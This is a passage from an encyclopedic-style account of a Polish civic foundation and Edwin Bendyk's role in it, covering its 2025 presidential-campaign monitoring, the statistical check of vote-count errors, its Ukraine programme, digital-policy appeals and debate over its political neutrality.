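The Foundation followed the 2025 presidential campaign from January to June. With the research company Sotrender, it published eight reports on the candidates' use of social media, covering what they posted, how much they spent on advertising and whom they aimed it at. The researchers found that the online campaigns were more intense and professional than ever before. Organisations other than the candidates' committees played a growing part, and many messages stirred up emotions against the other side.

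The first-listed author of these reports is the lawyer Krzysztof Izdebski, who joined the Board that July. Bendyk did not write them, but he and three others wrote a separate study, *Prezydent na trudne czasy* ("A President for Hard Times"), which examined what voters wanted and what stories the candidates were telling them.

On 1 June Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, beat Trzaskowski by about 370,000 votes. Reports then emerged that some polling stations had miscounted, sometimes by swapping the two candidates' totals, and some of Trzaskowski's supporters demanded a recount. The Foundation asked whether the errors could have decided the election. Dominik Batorski, Jarosław Flis and Piotr Szulc analysed the results statistically and concluded that the errors had not changed the outcome. The Foundation's election experts then called on everyone to recognise the result, and on lawmakers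 to change the rules to make such errors rarer.

A follow-up paper defended linear regression as a tool for finding fraud. Researchers typically use it to predict each polling station's result from its first-round votes, then look for stations where the official count is far from the prediction. Swapped totals stand out, but the method is much weaker against a small shift everywhere. Moving 185,000 votes from one candidate to the other would have reversed the outcome, an average of six votes at each of about 32,000 polling stations. But such a fraud would need the cooperation of thousands of local commissions, on which both sides had members, so the conclusion still looks sound.

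The conclusion was also inconvenient for the Foundation's own circle. Endorsing the count meant accepting a president from the camp opposed to Trzaskowski, whose movement Bendyk had said probably shared the Foundation's vision of Poland.

### Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Foundation has concentrated much of its international work on Ukraine, and Bendyk is more involved in this work than in most of its programmes. The Foundation lists him at three conferences in Kyiv and one in Lviv during 2025. Two of the Kyiv conferences were part of the Poland–Ukraine Forum, which the Foundation organises with the Ukrainian International Renaissance Foundation. At the third, Polish and Ukrainian sociologists discussed how societies withstand war.

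With 13 co-authors, he wrote a "road map" for the negotiations that Poland and Ukraine will need if Ukraine is to join the European Union. He also contributed to *Solidarność i rozczarowanie* ("Solidarity and Disappointment"), a collection on relations between the two countries since 2022. His podcast, *Rozumieć Ukrainę*, had 16 episodes in 2025. The Foundation published the first ten in cooperation with the radio station TOK FM and the rest alone.

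In *Rewolucja na kartonie* ("Revolution on Cardboard"), one of his own essays that year, Bendyk returned to protest movements, a subject he knew well. In July 2025 the Ukrainian parliament stripped the country's anti-corruption bodies of their independence. Protesters, many of them young, came out with slogans on cardboard, and parliament reversed the law within days. The protests strongly resembled those in Poland against ACTA in 2012, which also forced a government to give up one particular measure very quickly.

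The Foundation also draws lessons for Poland from Ukraine. In *Odporność i solidarność* ("Resilience and Solidarity"), Bendyk and a group of mostly Ukrainian authors described how civil society had helped defend Ukraine. The Foundation then invited Polish officials, aid workers and local government representatives to discuss what Poland could copy.

In an October 2026 interview with LB.ua, Bendyk discussed declining sympathy for Ukrainians in Poland, rising violence against them and the influence of disinformation. A year earlier he had told the same site that Polish politicians were using Ukraine to unite conservative voters, which also made those voters more radical. In 2026 he also warned that if Polish opinion turned anti-European, supporting Ukraine's path into the EU would no longer make sense.

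It would be unfair to blame this on a programme that cost 1.2 million złoty in 2025, but forums and podcasts mostly reach people already interested in Ukraine. The Foundation's report on farming, *Podzielone plony* ("Divided Harvests"), probably has a better chance of persuading sceptics, because it addresses many Poles' fear that Ukrainian membership will hurt their farmers.

### Digital policy

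None of the programmes in the Foundation's 2025 accounts is specifically about AI. Its digital work falls under elections and the rule of law. The study of campaign advertising comes closest to Bendyk's worry about autonomy, since targeted advertising uses software to help shape voters' decisions in ways they may not notice.

In August 2025 the Foundation also signed Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apelujemy o przejrzyste wybory prezesa UKE* (2025), an appeal for an open choice of the next head of UKE, Poland's electronic communications regulator. The signatories wanted civil society representatives to be able to take part in the selection. Gąbka's *Apel w sprawie nowego szefa UKE* (2025) reports that the digital rights group Panoptykon led the appeal with 34 other organisations, arguing that the regulator had to be independent of both politicians and business to enforce the EU's rules for online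 platforms. Bendyk holds that institutions can direct technology, and their ability to do so depends on appointments like this one. There is no sign that he drafted the appeal himself.

### How neutral the Foundation is

The membership of the Foundation's Council gives critics a reason to doubt its neutrality. In 2020 the members included Andrzej Olechowski, a co-founder of Civic Platform, and Jan Krzysztof Bielecki, a former prime minister who had advised Donald Tusk's Civic Platform government. Jan Olbrycht, on the Council in 2025, had represented the same party in the European Parliament. These ties, along with money from Soros and Brussels, make it easy to portray the Foundation as the research department of one political camp. Bendyk said it had no active party members, but that doesn't fully answer the criticism, because people can leave a party and keep its outlook. He himself described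 the Foundation's members as liberally minded.

The Foundation's discussions include a wider range of political views. Konrad Szymański, who was minister for European affairs under PiS, took part in its meetings on Ukraine in 2025. Jacek Siewiera, who had headed the National Security Bureau under the conservative president Andrzej Duda, travelled to Kyiv with its delegation. Both men were invited guests, however, and neither has a vote on who leads the Foundation.

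Tusk returned to power in December 2023, and the Foundation has since criticised his parliamentary majority, even though it might be expected to like his government. In December 2025 its legislation monitors reported that parliament had at first passed fewer unnecessary laws, but had then gone back to rushing bills through and cutting short public consultation. In February 2026 the Foundation signed Helsińska Fundacja Praw Człowieka's *List otwarty organizacji społecznych w sprawie Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026), an open letter in which civic groups promised to press for proper repair of Poland's constitutional court whatever the majority in parliament.
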